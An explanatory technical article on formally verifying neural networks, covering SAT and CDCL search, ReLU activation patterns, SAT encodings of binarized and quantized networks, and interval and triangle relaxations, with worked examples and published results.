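# Verifying neural networks with SAT solvers and tree search

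## The question put to the verifier, and how a SAT solver searches

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so they can't all be tested. One family of methods instead searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, and uses a SAT solver to direct the search. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. This approach suits networks whose neurons work like switches. The solver searches over patterns of "on" and "off", and a numerical method checks each pattern against the network's arithmetic. The search ends with either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

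### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a value z. The neuron then applies an activation function to z, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Output neurons usually output z unchanged. A network with n inputs and m outputs is therefore a function f from n real numbers to m real numbers. A classifier is a network that outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, need no separate theory because they can be treated as linear neurons that share weights, as in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017).

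A verification query consists of a network f, a bounded set C of allowed inputs and a property P of the output. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, write the claim to prove as an implication:

x ∈ C and y = f(x) ⟹ P(y)

The query is whether C contains a counterexample, an x for which P(f(x)) is false. If the verifier returns "satisfiable", such an x exists and it can print that x. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such x exists and the property is proven.

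Some properties come from the task the network is built for. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives an example for a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. When the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower, the score for doing nothing should stay below 1,500. Writing such a rule requires an expert in the field, and even an expert may miss cases.

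Local robustness needs much less knowledge, which helps to explain why researchers have studied it more than any other property. Given an input a that the network puts in class c, and a distance ε, the set C contains every x with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for each coordinate i. The property is that the score of class c stays at least as high as every other score throughout C. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels can independently become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the scale. The property can fail in nine ways, one for each wrong digit. Bunel and colleagues combine these into a single number by adding layers to the network that subtract each rival score from the score of class c and take the smallest difference. The verifier then searches for an input that makes this number negative.

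Testing on samples establishes much less than verification does. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and the input sets here are too large to test exhaustively. Trying only the lightest and darkest allowed value of each pixel would already take 2^784 images, a number with 237 digits, and a violation could still lie between those values. If a million random samples produce no failure, that is evidence that failures are rare under that kind of sampling, but it doesn't rule them out, and an attacker who can choose the input needs only one.

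A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. A program that only hunts for counterexamples is trivially sound because it never declares anything proven, but it can't settle an unsatisfiable query. Other methods are sound but incomplete because they analyze a looser description of the network. Albarghouthi's example is the sigmoid, the S-shaped activation function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which linear arithmetic cannot express exactly. His encoding cuts the z-axis into pieces and records only a range of outputs for each. For z between 0 and 1, for instance, it allows any output from 0.5 to 0.73. If this looser description allows no violation, the real network has none. But a violation it does allow may be spurious, because it may rely on a point that isn't on the real curve. ReLU avoids this problem because two straight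 pieces describe it exactly.

### Phases, and the number of cases

The two straight pieces are the neuron's phases. In the active phase, z ≥ 0 and the output equals z. In the inactive phase, z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. Both phases give an output of 0 at z = 0, so either can be used there.

Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, each output of the first layer is either zero or a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The second layer forms weighted sums of those outputs, which are again weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant, and so on through the last layer, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Each phase also limits where the formula applies by adding a linear inequality, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. Ehlers shows that the query is then a linear program, the problem of optimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, which good software has been able to solve for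 decades.

Only unstable neurons, those that can be in either phase for inputs in C, add to the number of cases. If a neuron's z stays between 0.5 and 3 for every input in C, the neuron is always active and needs no decision. With k unstable neurons, the query splits into at most 2^k linear cases. The number k depends on the query as well as the network, because a larger ε lets each z move further, so more neurons become unstable.

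The count is an upper limit because some patterns fit no input. Consider two neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). The second is active only when x ≥ 1, where the first is also active, so one of the four patterns is impossible. Even without the impossible patterns, there can be too many cases to check one by one. Ten unstable neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and fifty give up to about 10^15. At one millisecond per linear program, checking every case for fifty neurons would take up to about 36,000 years.

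### A network small enough to solve by hand

Let the inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The query is whether y can reach 2.5. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −2 to 2, so both hidden neurons are unstable and there are four cases.

| h1 | h2 | Where the pattern applies | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2, where x1 = 1 |
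| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, x2 cancels out and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2 because x1 is at most 1. No other row gives a larger y, so the maximum is 2. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the property "y stays below 2.5" holds for every point of the input square. If the query had been whether y can reach 1.5, the single input (1, 0) would have shown that it can, since it gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and y = 2. Each hidden neuron can reach 2, but they do so at different corners of the square, so y cannot reach 4.

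### How a SAT solver searches

Checking every row works for four cases but is infeasible for 2^50. The choice among them has the form of a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, with one true-or-false variable per unstable neuron and constraints on which combinations can occur. SAT solvers are much older than neural network verification. Their basic method, DPLL, is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland and dates from the early 1960s. Most modern solvers use its descendant, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which appeared in the mid-1990s.

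A SAT solver takes a formula made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause consists of literals joined by "or" (∨), and a literal is a variable p or its negation ¬p. An assignment of true and false to the variables therefore satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. Albarghouthi describes a standard conversion, Tseitin's transformation, that turns any logical formula into this format by introducing helper variables. The size of the result grows only in proportion to the original.

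**Unit propagation.** Albarghouthi starts with three clauses:

(p), (¬p ∨ r), (¬r ∨ q)

The clause (p) has a single literal, so p must be true. That makes ¬p false, so the second clause can hold only if r is true. Then ¬r is false, so q must be true for the third clause to hold. All three variables now have values, and the solver hasn't had to guess. In general, when all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true. The solver applies this rule until it yields no new values.

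**Decision, conflict and backtracking.** Propagation soon stalls on most formulas. Here is one with four clauses:

1. (q ∨ r ∨ s)
2. (r ∨ ¬s)
3. (¬r ∨ s)
4. (¬r ∨ ¬s)

No clause has just one literal, so the solver has to make a decision, which means picking a variable and trying a value. Suppose it tries q = false. Clause 1 shrinks to (r ∨ s), which still forces nothing, so the solver makes a second decision, r = true. Now clause 3 forces s = true. With r and s both true, clause 4 has no true literal, which is called a conflict.

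Plain DPLL responds by backtracking: it undoes the latest decision and tries the other value. With r = false, clause 2 forces s = false, and clause 1 fails. Both values of r have failed under q = false, so the solver goes back one step further and sets q = true. The whole search looks like this:

```
start
├── q = false
│   ├── r = true   → s = true    clause 4 fails
│   └── r = false  → s = false   clause 1 fails
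└── q = true
    ├── r = true   → s = true    clause 4 fails
    └── r = false  → s = false   all clauses hold
```

The formula is satisfiable, with q true and r and s false. Three variables have eight possible assignments, but propagation reduced the search tree to four leaves. The third leaf repeats the conflict at the first, because r = true fails whatever the value of q and the solver did not record this.

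**Clause learning.** CDCL keeps such a record. For every variable that propagation sets, the solver stores the clause that forced its value, and at a conflict it traces these clauses backwards. In the example, the failing clause is (¬r ∨ ¬s), and clause 3, (¬r ∨ s), had forced s. Any value of s satisfies only one of these clauses, so the other must be satisfied by one of its remaining literals. The solver can therefore merge the two clauses and drop s. This step, called resolution, gives (¬r) here, which means that r must be false whatever the value of q.

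The solver adds (¬r) to the formula as a new clause. As the clause doesn't mention q, the solver can also cancel the decision on q and return to the root:

```
start
├── q = false
│   └── r = true   → s = true    clause 4 fails, learn (¬r)
└── r = false      → s = false   → q = true   all clauses hold
```

At the root, the learned clause forces r = false, clause 2 forces s = false, and clause 1 then forces q = true. After one conflict, the solver needs no decisions on its second attempt.

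Removing q from clause 1, which leaves (r ∨ s), shows how a solver proves that a formula has no solution. The solver tries r = true, reaches the same conflict and learns (¬r). Back at the root, propagation sets r and s to false, which makes clause 1 false. No decision is left to undo, so the clauses contradict one another and the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

On larger formulas the learned clause usually has several literals and determines how far back the solver goes. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) works through a six-clause case in which the conflict appears after the fifth decision. If the solver traces the conflict all the way back to decisions, it learns a clause with three literals. It can instead stop at a point where a single value from the fifth level accounts for everything that went wrong at that level, and it then learns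 a clause with two literals, one set at the fifth level and one at the second. The solver Chaff, which made this stopping rule standard, jumps straight back to the second level and drops the decisions in between, which had no part in this explanation of the conflict. At the second level, the new clause immediately forces a value.

Each learned clause follows from clauses the solver already had, so adding it neither removes nor creates solutions, and Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that CDCL remains sound and complete, like DPLL. However, learned clauses take up memory. Their number grows with the number of conflicts, in the worst case exponentially in the number of variables, and long clauses rarely prune much of the search. Solvers therefore delete learned clauses that are long or have not been used for some time.

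**Restarts.** A poor early decision can trap the search in a part of the tree that takes exponentially longer than the rest. Solvers therefore occasionally undo all their decisions and start again from the root, keeping the clauses they have learned. In the four-clause formula, the jump back to the root was effectively a restart. It undid q = false but kept (¬r), and propagation then gave the answer. On a bigger formula, the solver will also choose different variables after a restart. Chaff, for instance, favours literals that occur in many clauses, and each learned clause changes those counts. Restarting too often might keep a solver from ever finishing, so solvers either lengthen the interval between restarts or rely on learned clauses to guarantee progress. Marques-Silva and colleagues report that keeping one learned clause from each round is enough for completeness.

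Much of the speed comes from simpler engineering. A solver spends its time looking for clauses that have just been left with only one literal that can make them true, and checking every clause after every assignment would be slow. Chaff watches only two literals per clause, neither of them false, and checks a clause again only when one of the two becomes false. It can keep watching the same literals when it backtracks. Even with these techniques, the search still grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case.

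### From true and false to arithmetic

A SAT solver handles only true and false, so it cannot detect that x1 + x2 ≥ 3 is impossible when x1 and x2 are each at most 1. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver lets a Boolean variable stand for such an inequality and passes the chosen inequalities to a second program, the theory solver, which checks whether any real numbers satisfy them all.

In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied solving of this kind to a network that computed one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its six joints. Bunel and colleagues mention an older method by Zakrzewski for networks with one hidden layer, but Albarghouthi knows of no earlier encoding of a network as constraints for verification. The network had six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, though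 Ehlers gives its size as 6 nodes. The hidden neurons were sigmoids, so Pulina and Tacchella replaced each curve with a row of boxes and gave this looser version of the network to the solver HySAT. If HySAT found no violation, the real network was safe. If it found a violation that did not occur in the real network, their program made the boxes narrower and tried again, a loop known as abstraction refinement. All the training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the network's typical error on examples left out of training was 0.024 metres, which would normally count as very good. They nevertheless used HySAT to find joint angles for which the output went beyond 0.55 metres, and the tightest limit they could prove was 0.575 metres. Even for a network this small, making the boxes a hundred times narrower raised the solver's running time in one check from 0.13 seconds to about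 27 hours.

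## Networks that translate directly into Boolean formulas

In a binarized network, every weight and every activation is either +1 or −1. A SAT solver can handle the whole verification query without a theory solver, because the only arithmetic left is counting. Engineers use binarized networks on phones and embedded devices to save memory and energy, usually with some loss of accuracy.

### A neuron that counts

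A binarized neuron outputs +1 if its z is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Each term of z is an input times a weight, which is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they differ. If a of the n inputs agree with their weights, the terms add up to a − (n − a), or 2a − n. With a bias b, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when 2a − n + b ≥ 0, which means that a is at least k, where k is (n − b)/2 rounded up. A condition that at least k of n literals are true is called a cardinality constraint.

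Take a neuron with three inputs, weights (+1, −1, +1) and bias 0, and read +1 as true and −1 as false. The first input agrees with its weight when x1 is true, the second when x2 is false and the third when x3 is true. Here k is 3/2 rounded up, so the output y is true exactly when at least two of x1, ¬x2 and x3 hold. Six clauses express this:

1. (¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ y)
2. (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ y)
3. (x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ y)
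4. (x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬y)
5. (x1 ∨ x3 ∨ ¬y)
6. (¬x2 ∨ x3 ∨ ¬y)

Clauses 1 to 3 force y to be true when two of the literals are true, with one clause per pair. Clauses 4 to 6 force y to be false when two of them are false. Unit propagation can work from the neuron's inputs to its output or from its output back to its inputs. If x1 is true and x2 is false, clause 1 makes y true before x3 has a value. If y is true and x1 is false, clauses 4 and 5 make x2 false and x3 true.

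A robustness query on this single neuron illustrates the method. Suppose the original input has x1 true, x2 false and x3 true, so y is true, and the query is whether changing at most one input can make y false. With at most one change, at least two of the literals x1, ¬x2 and x3 still hold, which adds the clauses (x1 ∨ ¬x2), (x1 ∨ x3) and (¬x2 ∨ x3). Setting y to false shortens clauses 1 to 3 to (¬x1 ∨ x2), (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3) and (x2 ∨ ¬x3). If the solver tries x1 = true, propagation makes x2 true and x3 false, so (¬x2 ∨ x3) fails and the solver learns (¬x1). With x1 false, propagation makes x2 false and x3 true, so (x2 ∨ ¬x3) fails. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the neuron is robust to any single change to this input.

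Trained binarized networks usually place a batch normalization step between the sum and the sign. This step keeps the sums in a convenient range during training, but afterwards it only shifts and scales them by fixed amounts, so it can be absorbed into k. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2017) gives an example with weights (+1, −1) in which the shift and scale turn the test into x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27. The left side can only be −2, 0 or 2, so rounding the threshold doesn't change the result, and the test becomes "at least one of x1 and ¬x2". The formula therefore describes the network exactly, even though some of the network's parameters are real numbers.

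### Counting without listing every subset

Writing a clause for each pair works for three inputs. For "at least 50 of 100", making y true would take one clause for each set of 50 literals, or about 10^29 clauses, and making y false would take roughly as many again. The formula for even one such neuron would be too large for any computer to store.

Narodytska and colleagues avoid this with a sequential counter, which Carsten Sinz had published in 2005. It adds helper variables r(i, j), each of which means "at least j of the first i literals are true". The rule for filling them in is

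r(i, j) ⟺ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1))

In words, the count has reached j if it had already done so, or if it stood at j − 1 and literal i is true. For the neuron above with x1, x2 and x3 all true, the counter looks like this:

| Literal | Value | At least 1 so far | At least 2 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | true | true | false |
| ¬x2 | false | true | false |
| x3 | true | true | true |

The counter has n rows and k columns, and its bottom right entry is the neuron's output. Each entry is a helper variable that needs at most four clauses, so encoding "at least 50 of 100" takes 5,000 helper variables and at most about 20,000 clauses.

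### Encoding the inputs and the property

The formula also has to describe the allowed inputs. Pixel values are integers, and local robustness limits each one to a short range. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) represents a pixel that may be 3, 4 or 5 as 3 + t1 + t2, where t1 and t2 are Boolean variables that count as 1 when true. It adds the clause (t1 ∨ ¬t2), which allows t2 to be true only if t1 is, so that there is only one way to write 4.

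Jia and Rinard also round the pixel values, which makes the input part of the formula much smaller. For their handwritten-digit networks, they used steps of 0.61 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A brightness change of up to 0.3 can then shift a pixel's rounded value by at most one step, so each pixel needs at most one Boolean variable. A completely black pixel needs none because its rounded value cannot change.

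The last layer outputs a score for each class, without taking the sign. To compare two classes, the encoding subtracts one score from the other. Inputs for which both classes have the same weight cancel out, and the rest share a common factor of two, so "class i scores higher than class c" is another cardinality constraint. A counterexample to local robustness exists if any wrong class scores higher than the right one. The encoding expresses this condition as a single clause with one literal per wrong class.

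Narodytska and colleagues reuse the same encoding to check whether two networks, such as a network and its compressed version, always give the same output. They encode both networks with shared inputs and require the outputs to differ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the networks are equivalent. They also check whether one fixed disturbance makes a network misclassify a given share of a set of images, by encoding a copy of the network for each image.

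### How large the networks could be

Narodytska and colleagues verified a network with 200 neurons in its first layer, 100 in each of the next three, and a final layer for the ten digits. It correctly classified 95.7% of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and 70% of a version with patches of photographs behind the digits. They picked 200 correctly classified images from each set and allowed five minutes per query. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

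On the digits with photographic backgrounds, the SAT solver Glucose settled 191 of the 200 queries when each pixel could change by 1, and it proved 138 images robust. When each pixel could change by 5, it settled 104 and proved 3 robust. Glucose did better on this purely binary problem than an integer linear programming solver, which optimises linear quantities over whole numbers and settled 143 and 70 queries respectively on the same networks.

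Narodytska and colleagues also tried splitting the formula in two after the first layer. One solver call finds first-layer outputs that some allowed input can produce, and a second checks whether the remaining layers can turn them into a wrong answer. If they can't, the solver extracts a subset of those outputs that is enough to rule out a wrong answer and forbids that combination, much as CDCL learns a clause. This raised the number of settled queries from 104 to 116 in the hardest case, but on plain MNIST digits it settled slightly fewer than the single formula.

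Binary weights also create repetition that a verifier can remove. If two neurons in a layer have the same weights on 40 of their inputs, they count the same 40 literals. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) translates the network into a digital circuit, builds each shared count once, and converts the circuit to clauses with tools from chip design. Finding the best way to share is itself NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so the paper uses a greedy search.

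The largest networks Cheng and colleagues tested read traffic signs from 2,352 binary inputs and had three hidden layers of 500 or 1,000 neurons. The solver had to determine whether any input could give two classes, such as "stop" and "priority road", high scores at the same time. For the network with layers of 1,000, the plain encoding ran out of memory, while the shared version found such an input in just under ten minutes for each of four thresholds. The largest network for which the solver proved that no such input exists had layers of 500, and sharing increased the solving time there from 31 to 41 minutes. With the threshold lowered from 95% to 60%, neither version finished in 90 minutes. Cheng and colleagues suspect that 60% is close to the point where the answer changes from unsatisfiable to satisfiable.

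### Changing the solver and the training

Jia and Rinard obtained much shorter times by changing both the solver and the networks. Their solver, MiniSatCS, stores each cardinality constraint as a single item instead of translating it into clauses, and keeps a running count of the literals that are already true or false. When the count determines the output, the solver sets it. When the output is known and the count has reached its limit, the solver sets the remaining inputs. In the three-input neuron, if y is false and x1 is true, then ¬x2 and x3 must both be false. On one convolutional network for MNIST, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds per image on average. MiniSat, the solver it extends, took 226 seconds with sequential counters.

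Training sometimes made a larger difference. A weight of zero removes an input from the count, so networks with many zero weights produce smaller formulas. The usual method sets every weight below a cut-off to zero, but this left the first two layers of a small convolutional network with only 16% and 40% zeros. These layers apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so each nonzero weight appears in many constraints. Jia and Rinard instead learn a separate on/off mask for the weights, which gave about 90% zeros in both layers. The share of zeros in the whole network rose only from 81% to 84%, and accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.4%, but mean solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

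A larger network also needed a training penalty on high counting thresholds. A neuron whose output changes once three literals are true is easier for the solver to settle than one that needs 150. In a network trained to resist changes of 0.3 per pixel, the penalty cut the average threshold from 148 to 2.7. Before the penalty, 65% of the test queries hit the one-hour limit; afterwards, queries took 0.005 seconds on average, but accuracy dropped from 98.9% to 96.3%.

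The table compares their larger network with an ordinary real-valued network of the same layout, which Xiao and colleagues trained to be easy to verify. CIFAR10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. "Proven robust" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change alters the answer.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proven robust | Mean time per image |
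|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | binarized | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | real-valued | 99.0% | 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | binarized | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | real-valued | 97.5% | 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | binarized | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 s |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | real-valued | 61.4% | 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | binarized | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 s |
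| CIFAR10, 8/255 | real-valued | 42.8% | 19.8% | 422 s |

The binarized network is more than a thousand times faster in every row, but the comparison has limits. Jia and Rinard took the results for the real-valued network from the earlier paper, which tested it on only 1,000 images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, 24% of the real-valued network's queries timed out, so its true robustness may be higher than 59.6%. The binarized network also misclassifies more than half of the unaltered CIFAR10 images, and a proof of robustness is of little use for those images.

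On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a standard attack that follows the network's gradient failed to change the answer for 87.9% of the images. The solver resolved every query and found that only 77.6% were robust, so the attack missed an existing counterexample for roughly one test image in ten.

### Counting the counterexamples

A SAT solver stops at the first solution it finds, while a model counter counts all of a formula's solutions. For example, the neuron with weights (+1, −1, +1) outputs true for four of its eight possible inputs. If a network has binary inputs, dividing the number of counterexamples by the number of allowed inputs gives the chance that a randomly chosen allowed input breaks the property.

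Counting solutions distinguishes a network that fails on half of its inputs from one that fails on a single input, whereas an ordinary query returns "satisfiable" for both. Sampling can also estimate how common frequent failures are, but it usually misses very rare ones. The count is correct only if the encoding gives each input exactly one solution. Sequential counters meet this condition because the inputs fix the value of every helper variable, and the thermometer rule meets it for pixels.

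Baluta, Shen and colleagues introduced NPAQ, a tool for such counts, in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (2019). It estimates the count to within a chosen margin of error, because exact counting is usually harder than finding one solution. Jia and Rinard write that researchers have studied several questions about binarized networks in this form, including fairness and Trojan attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a network.

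### Binarized traffic signs in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, also includes a benchmark of binarized networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes three convolutional networks that sort German traffic signs into 43 classes. They have between 905,120 and 1,775,264 parameters, nearly all of them binary, and classify between 81.5% and 96.5% of the German test images correctly. The benchmark uses three images per network and lets every pixel value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, giving 45 local robustness queries, each with a 480-second time limit.

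These queries are larger than those the SAT encodings above have handled. The biggest network takes colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. If each number can change by up to 15 in either direction, it can take up to 31 values, so a thermometer encoding without coarser rounding would need up to 30 Boolean variables per number, or about 370,000 for the input alone.

Five of the thirteen tools entered every benchmark: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, n2v, vibecheck and SuperSimple. All five are general-purpose verifiers that compute bounds or sets of possible values for each layer, and most can also split a query into cases. NeuralSAT, which combines CDCL with such bounds, entered every benchmark in the regular track, which includes the traffic-sign benchmark according to the competition's benchmark statistics. No team's description mentions turning a binarized layer into clauses. The benchmark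 therefore tests general-purpose tools on neurons whose output jumps from −1 to +1, not the dedicated encodings of Narodytska, Cheng, Jia and their colleagues.

### Fixed-point networks, bit by bit

Many networks in everyday use are quantized rather than binarized or real-valued. They store each weight and activation as a whole number, usually of four to eight bits, with a fixed position for the decimal point. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) mention in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that the computer in Tesla's driver-assistance system runs 8-bit networks. A property that holds for the original network can fail after quantization rounds its values, so a proof about the original does not cover the quantized version.

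A layer of such a network multiplies, adds, drops the lowest bits of the sum and clamps the result between zero and the largest number that fits. A computer does this with logic gates, and each gate can be written as a small Boolean formula. The translation therefore uses a variable for each bit and a few clauses for each gate.

Multiplying a two-bit number x by 3 shows how it works. Let x0 be the lower bit and x1 the upper one. Since 3x = x + 2x, and doubling a number only moves its bits one place to the left, the circuit has to add x to a shifted copy of itself:

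- bit 0 of the result is x0
- bit 1 is true if exactly one of x0 and x1 is true, and there is a carry c if both are
- bit 2 is true if exactly one of x1 and c is true
- bit 3 is true if both x1 and c are

For x = 3, both bits are true and the result is 1001, which is binary for 9. An "exactly one" gate takes four clauses and a "both" gate takes three, so this multiplication takes fourteen clauses. In a binarized network, multiplying by a weight takes no clauses, because the weight only determines whether x or ¬x is counted.

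The computation required rises quickly with the number of bits. The product of two k-bit numbers can need 2k bits, and Henzinger and colleagues calculate that adding n such products without overflow takes 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits. For a 6-bit neuron with 784 inputs, this comes to 23 bits. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) reports that negative numbers slowed the solver Bitwuzla considerably, so the paper's encoding keeps all multiplications non-negative and moves the negative part into one subtraction per neuron.

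Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit network with layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons and 52,650 parameters, nearly all of which are weights that require a multiplication. They made three changes to an earlier encoding. They computed an interval for each neuron's value and removed the parts of the activation function that the value could never reach, used the same intervals to give each number only as many bits as it needed, and reused the results of multiplications, since 6x is 3x shifted by one bit. With the earlier encoding, the same SAT solver settled 92 of 99 MNIST queries at the smallest input change and 1 at four times that size. With the new encoding, it settled all 99 at the smallest change and 54 at the larger one. The median time for settled queries fell from 2,798 seconds to 5.

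Nearly all the gain came from removing unreachable parts of the activation function. Without that step, the share of settled queries fell from 81% to 23%. It stayed at 81% without the reuse of multiplications. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the other two changes create extra links between variables, which would hinder the quick local search their solver tries before it turns everything into clauses.

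They also prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe some of those problems are much harder than verifying real-valued ReLU networks, which is NP-complete. The proof relies on numbers with exponentially many bits and on properties that combine those bits in ways that robustness queries do not. For an 8-bit network and an ordinary robustness property, running the network is a quick way to check a proposed counterexample, so the problem stays in NP. The theorem therefore explains little of the difficulty with the 6-bit network.

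### Why real-valued networks take another route

In principle, the same translation works for an ordinary network, since it also computes with a finite number of bits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 significant bits, so a simple multiplication circuit forms 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. Each addition must line up the two numbers and round the result. Henzinger and colleagues call verification methods for this kind of arithmetic "extremely inefficient". They also cite an earlier finding that removing one bit from every number in a quantized network halved the solver's running time on average. If the time doubled with each added bit from 6 to 24, which is only a rough guess, it would grow by a factor of about 260,000.

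Most verifiers treat the weights and activations as exact real numbers and ignore rounding. For a ReLU network, this removes almost all of the Boolean variables. A bit-by-bit encoding needs many variables for every number in the network, whereas the real-valued version needs only one for each unstable neuron, because a linear program can handle the rest once the phases are known. This simplification does not work for quantized networks, because rounding turns the two straight pieces of ReLU into a step function with up to 64 levels for a 6-bit output. Ignoring rounding also means that the proof covers an idealised network rather than the exact program that runs, and Jia and Rinard have constructed counterexamples that exploit the difference.

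## Checking part of an activation pattern with bounds and linear programs

Once the solver has chosen a phase for every unstable neuron in a real-valued ReLU network, a linear program can settle the query for that pattern. With k unstable neurons, checking only complete patterns could mean checking up to 2^k of them, so verifiers also test partial patterns. In the two-neuron network from the first section, both inputs range over [−1, 1] and the query is whether y = h1 + h2 can reach 2.5. Suppose the solver has decided only that h1 is inactive. Then y = h2, which is at most 2, so y can't reach 2.5 whichever phase h2 is in. This check rules out two of the four patterns. With 50 unstable neurons, rejecting a choice of 10 phases rules out 2^40 patterns, about a trillion.

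On larger networks, computing the exact maximum of a branch usually takes too long, so the verifier uses a relaxation. This is a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and possibly some that the network can't produce. The boxes that Pulina and Tacchella put around the sigmoid are one example. If the relaxation allows no violation, the verifier discards the branch. Otherwise it decides another phase or computes a tighter relaxation.

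### Interval arithmetic

The fastest check starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. For the upper limit of z, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of the value it applies to and each negative weight by the lower limit, then adds the results and the constant. For the lower limit, it swaps the two. ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero. This takes about as long as running the network twice.

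In the example, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 both range from −2 to 2, so h1 and h2 range from 0 to 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is too high to refute the query because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although they reach 2 at different corners of the input square.

Intervals are still useful for finding stable neurons, which need no Boolean variable because their range doesn't cross zero. Each decision can make more neurons stable. Suppose a later neuron has z = h2 − h1, with an interval of [−2, 2]. Once the solver makes h1 inactive, z equals h2, which is between 0 and 2, so the later neuron must be active. Ehlers's solver runs this propagation after every decision, much as a SAT solver runs unit propagation. The running time is proportional to the size of the network, and much shorter than that of solving a linear program.

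### The triangle relaxation

A linear program (LP) can keep track of the inputs that neurons share, but it can't express the bend in ReLU. Ehlers encloses the bend in a triangle. If interval arithmetic has shown that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the neuron's output h has to satisfy three constraints:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two constraints follow the two pieces of ReLU from below. The third is the line that joins the ends of the graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). The LP combines these triangles with the network's weighted sums and the limits on its inputs, and returns the largest y that satisfies all the constraints.

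In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the third constraint becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Summing it over both neurons gives y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, y is at most x1 + 2, and therefore at most 3. The LP reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), where the triangles let each neuron output 1.5 although the real neurons output 1. This bound is tighter than 4, but it still doesn't refute the query.

When the solver decides a neuron's phase, the LP replaces that neuron's triangle with the exact constraints h = z and z ≥ 0 if the neuron is active, or h = 0 and z ≤ 0 if it is inactive. The table gives the largest y under each choice.

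| Phases decided | Intervals | Triangle LP | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| h1 inactive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h1 active | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| both active | 4 | 2 | 2 |

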